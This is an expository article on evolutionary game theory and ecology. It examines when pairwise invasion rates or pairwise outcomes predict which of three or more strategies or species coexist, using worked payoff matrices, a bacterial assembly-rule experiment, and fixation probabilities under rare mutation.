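# Predicting the coexistence of three or more strategies from pairwise invasions, and where the prediction fails

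## Strategies, invasion rates and the meaning of coexistence

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which each member follows a fixed way of behaving, called a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy can be a fighting style that animals inherit or a habit that people copy from successful neighbours. Ecologists apply much the same mathematics to species and bacterial strains. What an individual earns depends on what the others do, so as a strategy spreads, it changes the conditions that let it spread. One strategy may take over, or several may persist together.

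Analysts use pairwise invasion analysis to try to predict which of these will happen. They take the strategies two at a time, test whether a few users of one can spread in a population of the other, and infer from the results which mixtures of three or more will last. The method is appealing because there are usually far fewer pairs to test than mixtures. Ten strategies, for example, form 45 pairs but 968 mixtures of three or more. Whether the inference is sound depends on what the analyst measures in each pair and on how individuals meet.

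### Payoffs and the replicator equation

A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against itself and against every other strategy. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth 2 units. Hawks fight and doves give way. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury worth −6 units, so a hawk earns (2 − 6)/2 = −2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, and two doves split the resource equally.

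| Game 1: payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | −2 | 2 |
| dove | 0 | 1 |

In a well-mixed population, each individual is equally likely to meet any other. If hawks make up a share x of the population, a hawk earns −2x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 4x on average and a dove earns 1 − x. At x = 0.1, hawks earn 1.6 and doves earn 0.9, and the population average is 0.97.

The replicator equation turns these earnings into growth:

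dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. When hawks are a tenth of the population, their share grows at a rate of 1.6 − 0.97 = 0.63. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation by tracking the number of individuals using each strategy. If the users of strategy i multiply at the per-head rate fᵢ, the whole population multiplies at the average rate f̄, so the share of strategy i grows at the rate fᵢ − f̄. The equation assumes a very large population, and a strategy whose share starts at zero stays at zero.

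Many populations are not well mixed. In the simplest spatial models, individuals sit on the sites of a lattice, play only with their neighbours, and occasionally copy a neighbour who earns more. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) reviews these models. Even a crude restriction on who meets whom can change the outcome. Szabó and Fáth divide the hawk-dove population into owners and intruders, and every encounter is between an owner and an intruder. The stable mixture of hawks and doves disappears, and the population moves to a state in which all owners play hawk and all intruders play dove, or the reverse.

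### Invasion rates and the four pair outcomes

The invasion rate of strategy i into a population of strategy j is the growth rate of i while it is still rare. Nearly every opponent is then a j-player, so i earns pᵢⱼ, its entry in the payoff matrix, and the population average is pⱼⱼ, what j earns against itself. The invasion rate is the difference:

aᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − pⱼⱼ

In Game 1, hawks invade doves at rate 2 − 1 = 1 and doves invade hawks at rate 0 − (−2) = 2. Rare users of the invading strategy multiply exponentially at first if the rate is positive and die out if it is negative.

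In a large, well-mixed population whose members meet two at a time, these rates can replace the payoff matrix in the replicator equation, however many strategies there are. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) notes that adding a constant to every entry in one column of the payoff matrix leaves the equation unchanged, because every strategy's payoff and the population average change by the same amount. Subtracting each column's diagonal entry from the whole column therefore leaves the dynamics unchanged and gives a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and invasion rates everywhere else.

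For two strategies the prediction takes a few lines. Let x be the share of strategy 1. With zeros on the diagonal, strategy 1 earns a₁₂(1 − x) and strategy 2 earns a₂₁x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a₁₂ − (a₁₂ + a₂₁)x]

The square bracket is a straight line in x. It equals a₁₂ when strategy 1 is absent and −a₂₁ when strategy 1 is everywhere, so the signs of the two invasion rates settle the outcome:

| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | Outcome |
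|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | strategy 1 excludes strategy 2 |
| negative | positive | strategy 2 excludes strategy 1 |
| positive | positive | both coexist at a stable mixture |
| negative | negative | bistability: whichever starts common enough wins |

When the signs agree, the bracket reaches zero at

x* = a₁₂/(a₁₂ + a₂₁)

When both rates are positive, strategy 1 settles at a share of x*. In Game 1, x* is 1/(1 + 2), so a third of the population plays hawk. This agrees with the general hawk-dove result in Szabó and Fáth, where the hawk share equals the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury (here 2/6). When both rates are negative, strategy 1 wins only if its share starts above x*.

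Even for two strategies, predicting coexistence from invasion rates depends on good mixing. In *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026) let the invasion rates vary from place to place while individuals move around. They found pairs that coexist stably from some starting points although one strategy cannot invade the other when rare.

### Invading a mixture

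An invader can also enter a population of several strategies that have settled at shares zⱼ. Its invasion rate is then its average payoff against these residents minus their average payoff against one another. In terms of the invasion-rate matrix, this is the weighted average of the invader's pairwise rates, Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ, minus a quantity that depends only on the residents. Freire and colleagues interpret this quantity as the mixture's resistance to invasion.

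The resistance can stop a third strategy from invading a mixture even if that strategy can invade each of the two pure populations. In Game 1, the invasion rates give a resistance of 2/3 at equilibrium. A third strategy that invades pure hawks and pure doves each at the rate 0.5 would therefore shrink in the mixture, at the rate 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/6.

Residents do not always settle to an equilibrium. *Permanence via invasion graphs* (Hofbauer and Schreiber, 2022) covers fluctuating mixtures by defining the invasion rate as the newcomer's per-head growth rate averaged over a long time. By the same measure, every resident has a rate of zero, since it neither grows without limit nor dies out. For the replicator equation with a payoff matrix, the long-run average equals the value at the residents' equilibrium, even if the residents cycle around that point and never reach it. This need not hold in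 other models. The paper cites a model of two predators competing for one prey, in which the second predator can invade while the first predator and the prey are cycling, but not when they are at their unstable equilibrium.

### What counts as coexistence

With two strategies in a well-mixed population, coexistence has one meaning. If each can invade the other, both persist from any starting point that includes both, and their shares settle at x*. With three or more strategies, coexistence can have several meanings, and a prediction may be right under one and wrong under another.

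An example in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (Zeeman, 1980) shows the difficulty. Its payoff matrix already has zeros on the diagonal, so the entries are invasion rates.

| Game 2: invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Strategy 1 excludes strategy 2. Strategies 1 and 3 are bistable, and strategy 1 needs more than 4/5 of the population to win. Strategies 2 and 3 coexist at shares of 5/8 and 3/8. In that mixture the residents earn 15/8 each, while a rare user of strategy 1 earns 6 × 5/8 − 4 × 3/8 = 18/8, so strategy 1 invades at the rate 3/8. The population then spirals into a stable equilibrium with a third of each strategy. But strategies 2 and 3 can't invade a population that consists almost entirely of strategy 1, because their invasion rates there are −3 and −1. All three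 strategies therefore persist if a little of strategy 1 is added to an established mixture of 2 and 3, but if strategy 1 is established first, small amounts of the other two die out. Zeeman made the same point about chemicals that sustain one another's production, where the order in which they enter the mixture can determine whether all of them survive.

Here the strategies coexist only from some starting points. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) describes the same pattern in a repeated social dilemma with many players, where a stable mixture of all three types exists even though a population of pure defectors cannot be invaded.

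Permanence is a stricter standard. A game is permanent if every population that starts with all the strategies present eventually keeps each one above a positive minimum share that is the same for all starting points. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe it as long-run safety from extinction through small, rare shocks. Game 2 is not permanent, even though it has a stable equilibrium. An experiment that always starts the strategies at equal shares could easily miss this.

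Permanence also does not require the population to settle at fixed shares. Sigmund (1998), in *The Population Dynamics of Conflict and Cooperation*, remarks that ecologists regard an ecosystem as stable even when it oscillates violently, provided its species are safe from extinction. A permanent replicator equation has exactly one equilibrium with all strategies present. Even if that equilibrium is unstable, each strategy's long-run average share converges to its equilibrium value, so the equilibrium is still useful for predicting how common each strategy will be on average.

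With three strategies, the replicator equation has no isolated cycle that attracts nearby populations. Closed orbits occur when payoffs are finely balanced, but they come in continuous families, and the starting point determines which one the population follows. With four or more strategies, attracting cycles are possible, and simulations also show chaos. Some oscillations only look like coexistence. In a loop of pairwise wins, such as rock-paper-scissors, each strategy in turn may come closer to taking over the population and stay near takeover for longer each time. No strategy's share ever reaches zero in the equation, but a finite population would eventually lose a strategy.

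### The link to ecology

Much of the evidence on coexistence comes from ecology, where the standard model is a set of Lotka-Volterra equations:

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the density of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate in an empty habitat, and cᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on the growth of species i, which is negative for competitors. Lotka-Volterra equations for n species are equivalent to a replicator equation with n + 1 strategies and follow the same paths, although densities can rise and fall together and shares must add up to one.

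The extra strategy, number 0, plays the part of empty space. It earns nothing against anyone. Species i earns cᵢⱼ against species j and rᵢ against empty space, and its density corresponds to the ratio yᵢ = xᵢ/x₀. The proof in *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) rests on the quotient rule of calculus, by which such a ratio grows at the rate fᵢ − f₀. Since f₀ is zero, that rate is

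fᵢ = x₀(rᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ)

This is the Lotka-Volterra growth rate times x₀. Because x₀ is positive, it changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path itself. A single species with dy/dt = y(1 − y) is an easy check. In its game, both invasion rates are 1, so the species and empty space each settle at a half. Their ratio is then y = 1, the density at which the species stops growing.

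A species that can invade a community in one description can therefore invade it in the other. The sizes of the invasion rates are harder to translate, because x₀ differs between resident communities. Two coexisting species correspond to a mixture of three strategies, but n species can be translated more directly into n strategies when all the species have the same growth rate in an empty habitat. In spatial models, total density varies from place to place, and Freire and colleagues point out that converting densities into local shares then no longer gives a replicator equation with movement simply added.

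### Which measurements on pairs are enough?

The signs of the invasion rates are sufficient to predict the outcome for two competitors, but may not be for three, as a small change to Game 2 shows. Game 3 is the same as Game 2 except that the rate at which strategy 1 invades strategy 2 is 5 instead of 6. The pair outcomes stay the same: strategy 1 excludes strategy 2, strategies 1 and 3 are bistable with the threshold at 4/5, and strategies 2 and 3 coexist at 5/8 and 3/8. But strategy 1 now earns only 13/8 in the mixture of 2 and 3, against the residents' 15/8, so it cannot invade. Three-way coexistence is also lost. Equal payoffs for all three strategies would require a negative share of strategy 1, so no equilibrium contains all three, and Hofbauer and Sigmund state that every population without such an equilibrium heads towards the loss of at least one strategy.

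Game 2 and Game 3 have the same pairwise winners, so only the full matrix of invasion rates distinguishes them. Predicting the outcome from that matrix assumes a large, well-mixed population whose members interact two at a time, and measuring every rate takes more work than recording winners. Researchers disagree about which pairwise measurements, if any, determine the outcome for three or more strategies. Some proposals use only the winners, some use the chance that a single newcomer takes over a finite population, and some use the sizes of all the invasion rates. Other researchers argue that pairs are the wrong unit, and test invaders against whole mixtures or alliances of strategies against each other.

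## Predicting survivors from who wins each pair

The proposal that needs the least information uses only the outcome of each pair. An analyst puts two strategies together, waits, and records whether one excludes the other or both persist. This requires no payoff matrix or model of how the strategies interact. Outcomes are also easier to measure reliably than rates, since two researchers may disagree about how fast one bacterium invades another but agree that it invades.

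### The assembly rule

In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) proposed such a rule for bacteria. It predicts that strategies that all coexist in pairs will survive together, and that any strategy a survivor excludes will die out.

Under the rule, a strategy dies out only if a surviving strategy excludes it. Suppose A excludes B, B excludes C, and A and C coexist. Nothing excludes A, so A survives and B dies out. Only B excludes C, so the rule predicts a lasting mixture of A and C.

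The same steps work for any number of strategies, as long as every pair ends in exclusion or coexistence and the exclusions never form a loop. The analyst keeps every strategy that no other excludes, removes those that the kept strategies exclude, and repeats both steps with the strategies not yet kept or removed. This always gives exactly one set of survivors.

The rule can fail to give a prediction when the pairwise outcomes form a loop. In rock-paper-scissors, if only rock survives, paper should have survived too, because no survivor excludes it. The same problem arises if only paper or only scissors survives. This may matter little for soil bacteria, because Gore (2017), in *Deterministic and stochastic effects in microbial community assembly*, reported no such loop in any of the 1,140 trios that can be drawn from 20 species. Bistable pairs need an extra convention. *Mortality causes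 universal changes in microbial community composition* treats both outcomes of the pair as possible, so the rule may predict more than one final community.

### The test with eight soil bacteria

Friedman, Higgins and Gore tested the rule on eight species of soil bacteria, which form 56 trios. They grew the competitors together in a liquid whose only carbon sources were galacturonic acid and serine, and every 48 hours they diluted the culture 1,500-fold into fresh liquid. After five cycles they spread the bacteria on plates and counted colonies, which look different for each species. A population that regrows fully after each dilution doubles ten to eleven times per cycle, so the experiment lasted about fifty generations. They tested each pair from two starting mixtures, with either species at 95% and the other at 5%.

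Nearly every competition led to a single stable community, whatever the starting proportions. The rule used the pair outcomes to predict which species would survive in trios, with about 90% accuracy.

That figure should be compared with a baseline, because most species survived anyway. A table in the supplement to *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms* lists the survivors for the 54 trios with reproducible results. All three species survived in 13 trios, two in 36, and one in 5. That makes 116 survivals out of a possible 162, so guessing that every species survives would be right 72% of the time. That guess would make 46 mistakes, compared with about 16 for a rule with 90% accuracy.

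This is a clear improvement, but the rule is right less often about whole communities than about single species. If each of those 16 mistakes fell in a different trio, the rule would give the wrong list of survivors for almost a third of them.

Growth rates of species grown alone were a poor substitute for pair contests in predicting survivors. Faster growers tended to win, but even when two species differed greatly in growth rate, they coexisted about as often as the faster one excluded the slower.

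Friedman and colleagues also fitted a Lotka-Volterra model, which takes account of how strongly each species affects the others, to the changing densities of single species and pairs. When they used it to simulate the larger competitions, it predicted survival no better than the rule. This is good evidence that pairwise outcomes can, in practice, predict survival as well as estimated interaction strengths. It is weaker evidence that the true strengths are irrelevant, because some of the estimates look unreliable. According to one, a species that barely grew on its own helped a second species almost 16 times as strongly as the second species limited itself.

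The two trios without reproducible results had a pair of species in common. To find out why the results varied, the researchers competed that pair again, with eight biological replicates and six starting proportions for each. Both species survived every time, but their final shares differed considerably between replicates, possibly because the bacteria had adapted while growing before the contest. Which species survived was therefore more repeatable than their shares, which favours a method based on survival, but this repeatability was not enough to make the two trios predictable.

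For sets of seven or all eight species, pairs alone were also not enough, and Friedman and colleagues had to add the results of the three-species competitions to reach a similar accuracy. Measuring every trio as well as every pair takes 84 competitions instead of 28. The evidence on large sets also covers far fewer communities than the evidence on trios, because eight species form only eight sets of seven and one set of eight.

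### Why signs are enough in a hierarchy

In one important case, the signs of the invasion rates determine the survivors exactly. Suppose the strategies form an exclusion hierarchy, a ranking in which each strategy excludes every strategy below it. With strategy 1 at the top, the invasion-rate matrix for four strategies has these signs:

| Invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 | into 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
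| strategy 1 | 0 | + | + | + |
| strategy 2 | − | 0 | + | + |
| strategy 3 | − | − | 0 | + |
| strategy 4 | − | − | − | 0 |

Apart from the zeros on the diagonal, the top row is positive and the bottom row is negative, so the top entry in every column is larger than the bottom entry. The top strategy therefore earns more than the bottom one in any mixture.

To turn this into a proof for n strategies, let δ be the smallest of the gaps a₁ⱼ − aₙⱼ, which are all positive. The shares xⱼ add up to one, so

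f₁ − fₙ = Σⱼ (a₁ⱼ − aₙⱼ)xⱼ ≥ δ

Under the replicator equation, the ratio xₙ/x₁ grows at the rate fₙ − f₁. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt). Since x₁ never exceeds one, xₙ falls to zero.

Strategy n − 1 is now at the bottom of the remaining hierarchy, and the same comparison applies to it. It may earn more than strategy 1 does against strategy n, whose share never reaches zero in the equation. But that share becomes too small for this advantage to outweigh the gap in the other columns. So strategy n − 1 dies out too, then strategy n − 2, and so on until only strategy 1 is left.

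The sizes of the rates affect how the population reaches its final state, but not which strategies survive. If strategy 2 invades strategy 3 at rate 10 and strategy 1 invades strategy 3 at rate 1, strategy 2 will at first outgrow strategy 1 in a population that is mostly strategy 3. Strategy 2 still loses in the end, because its gains depend on strategy 3, which is disappearing.

The result also holds for competing species in the Lotka-Volterra equations, but the proof needs an adjustment. The game equivalent to those equations has an extra strategy that represents empty space. Each species coexists with empty space, so the game is never a complete hierarchy.

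Suppose that every species harms or leaves unaffected the others, and that each has a positive carrying capacity Kᵢ, the density at which it settles when alone. Species i invades a settled population of species j at the rate aᵢⱼ = rᵢ + cᵢⱼKⱼ. Now measure each density as a fraction of its carrying capacity, uⱼ = yⱼ/Kⱼ, and let U be the sum of these fractions. The per-head growth rate of species i becomes

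gᵢ = rᵢ(1 − U) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

The first term describes crowding, which affects all species in proportion to their growth rates in an empty habitat. Dividing by those rates and subtracting removes it:

g₁/r₁ − gₙ/rₙ = Σⱼ (a₁ⱼ/r₁ − aₙⱼ/rₙ)uⱼ

In a hierarchy every bracket is positive, for the same reason as before. All the species grow when all are rare, so in the long run U stays away from zero and the sum stays above some positive number. The quantity (ln y₁)/r₁ − (ln yₙ)/rₙ therefore rises without limit. Competition keeps y₁ bounded, so yₙ must fall to zero. The same argument then applies to each remaining species up the ranking, until species 1 is alone at its carrying capacity.

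Mary Lou Zeeman (not the Zeeman of Game 2) proved a theorem of this kind in *Extinction in competitive Lotka-Volterra systems* (1995). The theorem gives simple algebraic conditions under which all but one of any number of competing species die out. *Extinction in nonautonomous competitive Lotka-Volterra systems* (Montes de Oca and Zeeman, 1996) extends the result to environments in which growth rates and strengths of competition change over time.

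### A strategy that coexists with each rival but not with both

The proof requires every pair to end in exclusion. When some pairs coexist, the assembly rule can fail even without higher-order interactions, in which a third species changes how two others affect each other. Gore remarked that these interactions, which biologists often suspect, were not necessarily the cause of the rule's mistakes in the bacterial trios. The next two games have no such interactions, since a strategy's payoff against another never depends on which other strategies are present. As in Game 2, the payoffs are also the invasion rates.

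| Game 4: invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| strategy 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every rate between different strategies is positive, so every pair coexists in equal shares, and the rule predicts that all three strategies will survive. But strategies 1 and 2 do so well against each other that strategy 3 cannot invade an even mixture of them. Each resident earns 4 × 1/2 = 2, while a rare user of strategy 3 earns only 1, so strategy 3 has a growth rate of 1 − 2 = −1.

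Strategy 3 dies out even if it starts common. Strategies 1 and 2 have payoffs 4x₂ + x₃ and 4x₁ + x₃, which average 2(x₁ + x₂) + x₃. Strategy 3's payoff is x₁ + x₂, which is always lower than that average by x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The ratio x₃/√(x₁x₂) therefore shrinks as e^(−t) from any starting point with all three strategies present, and the population ends up half strategy 1 and half strategy 2.

If strategies 1 and 2 invaded each other at rate 1.5 instead of 4, every pair would still coexist at equal shares. But residents of a mixture of 1 and 2 would then earn only 0.75, so strategy 3 would invade and all three would survive, as predicted. An analyst could not tell the two cases apart from the pair outcomes, even with the final shares of each pair.

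The failure is more striking if Game 4 is changed in a different way, so that strategies 1 and 2 each invade strategy 3 at rate −1 instead of 1. Strategy 3 then excludes each of them in pairs, and the rule predicts that it alone survives. But in an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 3 still earns 1 while the residents earn 2, so it cannot enter once that mixture is established. Winning every pair is enough in a hierarchy only because the losers cannot form lasting mixtures among themselves.

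When all the pairs coexist, the rule holds if the invasion rates are similar enough. Let m be the smallest rate and M the largest. In a mixture of k residents, an individual meets its own kind at least 1/k of the time on average and earns nothing from those meetings, so the residents' average payoff is at most M(1 − 1/k). A newcomer earns at least m. With three strategies, a newcomer faces at most two residents, so m > M/2 guarantees that it can always invade and that all three persist. With eight strategies, a newcomer may face seven residents, and the same guarantee requires m > 6M/7.

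Many games that fail this condition still have full coexistence. But the condition may partly explain why Friedman and colleagues needed more than pair outcomes for their larger communities. A mixture with more members can have a higher average payoff, which a newcomer may not match even if it does reasonably well against each member alone.

### A strategy that survives alongside the one that excludes it

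The rule can also make the opposite mistake and predict the loss of a strategy that survives.

| Game 5: invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| strategy 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Strategy 1 excludes strategy 2. Strategies 1 and 3 coexist at equal shares, and strategies 2 and 3 coexist at shares of 3/4 and 1/4. Since no strategy excludes strategy 1 or strategy 3, the rule predicts that those two will survive and strategy 2 will die out.

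In an even mixture of strategies 1 and 3, however, both residents earn 1/2, while a rare user of strategy 2 earns −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 1, so strategy 2 invades at rate 1/2. It does badly against strategy 1, but strategy 3 keeps strategy 1 at half the population, and strategy 2 earns three times as much against strategy 3 as strategy 1 does.

The population settles at shares of 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. Each strategy then earns 5/8:

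- strategy 1 earns 2 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8
- strategy 2 earns −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 3/8
- strategy 3 earns 1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/8

This equilibrium attracts every population that starts with all three strategies. A standard way to prove this is to find a quantity that keeps rising until the population reaches equilibrium. Here the quantity is the sum of the logarithms of the shares, weighted by their equilibrium values:

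W = (1/2) ln x₁ + (1/8) ln x₂ + (3/8) ln x₃

Its highest possible value occurs at the equilibrium. If d₁ = x₁ − 1/2 and d₂ = x₂ − 1/8 measure how far the first two shares are from their equilibrium values, the replicator equation gives

dW/dt = 2d₁² + 5d₁d₂ + 4d₂² = 2(d₁ + 5d₂/4)² + 7d₂²/8

The last expression is a sum of squares, so W rises everywhere except at the equilibrium. Coexistence in Game 5 does not depend on which strategies arrive first, unlike the three-way coexistence in Game 2. Game 5 is permanent, so it meets the strictest standard of coexistence.

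Again, changing only the size of one invasion rate would make the rule's prediction correct. If strategy 2 invaded strategy 3 at rate 1 instead of 3, all three pair outcomes would stay the same, but strategy 1 would earn more than strategy 2 in any population containing either of them, and strategy 2 would die out as predicted.

Game 5 shows what ecologists call emergent coexistence, in which species persist together in a community although some of them cannot coexist as a pair. This may be common in nature. *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, a news item from the Spanish research institute CNB-CSIC, describes experiments in which most species from stable communities could not coexist in isolated pairs. Testing strategy 2 against the established mixture of strategies 1 and 3 would have shown that it survives in Game 5, and invasion graphs organise such tests for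 larger sets of strategies.

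## Predicting long-run shares when new strategies arrive one at a time

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance plays no part. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates strategies even from a mixture that the equation predicts will last, such as the one in Game 5. Once a strategy has lost its last user, nobody can inherit or copy it, so without new arrivals everyone ends up using the same strategy, an outcome biologists call fixation.

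New strategies arise through genetic mutation or, among people, through mistakes and experiments, which the literature also calls mutations. The rare-mutation limit assumes that mutations are so rare that each new strategy takes over or vanishes before the next one appears. The population then hardly ever contains more than two strategies, so contests between pairs determine its history. The prediction is the fraction of time that everyone in the population uses each strategy.

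### Reducing the population to a chain of takeovers

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that pairwise invasions are enough to predict long-run shares in the limit of rare mutations. Their theorem covers processes, such as inheritance and imitation, in which, without mutation, an absent strategy stays absent and the population always becomes uniform in the end. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the approach to games between different populations. It lists best-response dynamics among the exceptions, because players who work out their best reply may choose a strategy that nobody is using.

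If mutations occur at a small rate μ, the population has two strategies for a fraction of the time proportional to μ, and three or more for a fraction that is negligible even compared with μ. It is uniform for the rest. What happens when three strategies meet therefore has no effect on the limit. Only the jumps between uniform states matter. For strategy i to replace strategy j, an i-mutant must appear in a population of j-players and then take over, so the replacement rate is

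λᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼρᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is the relative rate at which i-mutants appear among j-players, and ρᵢⱼ is the fixation probability, the chance that a single i-player takes over a population of j-players. The newcomer's subscript comes first, as with invasion rates.

The reduced chain takes far less computation than the full process. Hajihashemi and Aghababaei Samani (2022), in *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, analysed the full process for rock-paper-scissors, with one state for every possible composition of the population. Their formula gives about 4 trillion compositions for 100 individuals with ten strategies. The reduced chain for ten strategies has ten states and needs 90 fixation probabilities, two for each pair.

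### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Let φₖ be the chance that k mutants eventually take over a population of N. At each step, their number rises by one with probability uₖ, falls by one with probability dₖ, or stays the same. The chance of eventual takeover must equal its average value one step later, which gives

uₖ(φₖ₊₁ − φₖ) = dₖ(φₖ − φₖ₋₁)

So each gap between successive chances is qₖ = dₖ/uₖ times the gap before it. The first gap, from φ₀ = 0 to φ₁, is the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant. All N gaps add up to one, because N mutants have already taken over. Hence

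ρ = 1/(1 + Σₖ q₁q₂…qₖ)

with k running from 1 to N − 1.

The ratios qₖ depend on how strategies spread. In the Moran process, which Fudenberg and Imhof use in their main example, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Then qₖ is a resident's payoff divided by a mutant's payoff when there are k mutants. In the Fermi process, a random individual compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection. This gives qₖ = e^(−βΔₖ), where Δₖ is the mutants' payoff advantage when there are k of them. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) combines the Fermi rule with the chain of takeovers.

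If the two strategies always earn the same, every qₖ is 1 and the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/N. In a Moran process with 100 individuals, a mutant that always earns 10% more than the residents takes over with a probability of about 0.09, so most such mutants are lost, usually while they are still rare. A mutant that always earns 10% less takes over with a probability of a few in a million.

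A strategy can therefore fail to take over despite a positive invasion rate, or take over despite a negative one. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, recall the one-third law, which covers an example of the second case. When selection is weak and the population is large, a strategy in a bistable pair has a better chance of fixation than the neutral 1/N if it becomes the fitter of the two at a frequency below one third. It tends to shrink while rare, but its advantage at higher frequencies more than compensates.

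### Turning fixation chances into shares of time

Once the replacement rates are known, the long-run shares of time follow from a simple balance: the population must enter each uniform state as often as it leaves. If tᵢ is the share of time for which everyone uses strategy i, then for every i

Σⱼ λᵢⱼtⱼ = tᵢ Σⱼ λⱼᵢ

where both sums run over the other strategies, and the shares add up to one. Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem requires this set of equations to have only one solution. That is guaranteed if the population can get from every uniform state to every other through some sequence of takeovers. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof and extended the result to a wider class of imitation processes.

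Consider a loop in which strategy 2 replaces strategy 1, strategy 3 replaces strategy 2, and strategy 1 replaces strategy 3:

| Rate at which | replaces 1 | replaces 2 | replaces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| strategy 2 | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| strategy 3 | 0 | 0.25 | – |

In a loop, every jump must happen equally often in the long run, so 0.5t₁ = 0.25t₂ = 0.25t₃. Strategies 2 and 3 each last twice as long as strategy 1, so the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A strategy's share relative to the others depends on how slowly it is replaced. Strategy 2 replaces its predecessor fastest, but strategy 3 gains just as much from this. If strategy 2 replaced strategy 1 at rate 1 instead of 0.5, the shares would be 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

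The shares 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 are fractions of time. If a biologist sampled this population at a thousand random moments, everyone would be using strategy 1 in about 200 samples, strategy 2 in about 400 and strategy 3 in about 400. The biologist would almost never find two strategies together, let alone a lasting mixture in those proportions, so the strategies do not coexist in any of the senses introduced earlier.

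The chain can still answer a question that the replicator equation leaves open. Fudenberg and Imhof's example is a game in which all three pairs are bistable:

| Game 6: payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| strategy 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| strategy 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the replicator equation, whichever strategy is common enough at the start wins, and nothing more happens. In a small population with mutations, chance occasionally carries a newcomer past its threshold. For a Moran process with ten individuals, the formula gives these fixation probabilities:

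| Chance that one user takes over | a population of 1 | a population of 2 | a population of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | – | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| strategy 2 | 0.4% | – | 0.3% |
| strategy 3 | 0.5% | 4.6% | – |

All six fixation probabilities are below the neutral value of 10%, but a population of strategy 1 is the hardest to displace. With equal mutation rates, the population is all strategy 1 for 71.6% of the time, all strategy 2 for 6.1% and all strategy 3 for 22.3%.

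With 50 individuals and the same payoffs, strategy 3 holds the population 91.8% of the time and strategy 1 holds it 8.2% of the time. Strategy 3 does well because its users earn a payoff of 4 from one another. Since individuals don't play against themselves, each user has fewer such partners than the strategy's share of the population would suggest, and this has a much larger effect among 10 individuals than among 50. Invasion rates in an infinite population do not show this reversal between the two population sizes.

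Mutation rates also affect the long-run shares. Fudenberg and Imhof let users of strategy 2 mutate a hundred times less often than users of the other strategies. In the population of ten, strategy 2's share of the time rises from 6.1% to 86.7%, although its payoffs have not changed. In the population of 50, it rises only to 0.4%. An analyst who knows every payoff but has to guess the mutation rates could therefore badly mispredict the shares in the small population.

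Large populations often spend nearly all their time at a single strategy. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) proves that, for certain games with two or three strategies, the rate of cooperation in the rare-mutation limit tends to either 0 or 1 as the population grows, depending on which strategy prevails. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives conditions under which a single equilibrium prevails when mutations become rare and the population becomes large.

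### How rare mutations must be

The chain is exact only in the limit of zero mutation. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, calculated how small the mutation rate must be for two strategies in the Fermi process. They defined the error as half the sum, over all population compositions, of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities. If the two strategies do not coexist, a mutation rate below roughly E/(N ln N) is enough to keep this error below E.

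*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) treats any rate below 1/(N ln N) as small enough and uses simulations above it. This threshold is too high because it leaves out the factor E. At a rate of exactly 1/(N ln N), a population of 100 with two neutral strategies would be mixed most of the time. For the population to be mixed only 5% of the time, the rate would have to be about 5 in 100,000 per update, roughly 45 times lower.

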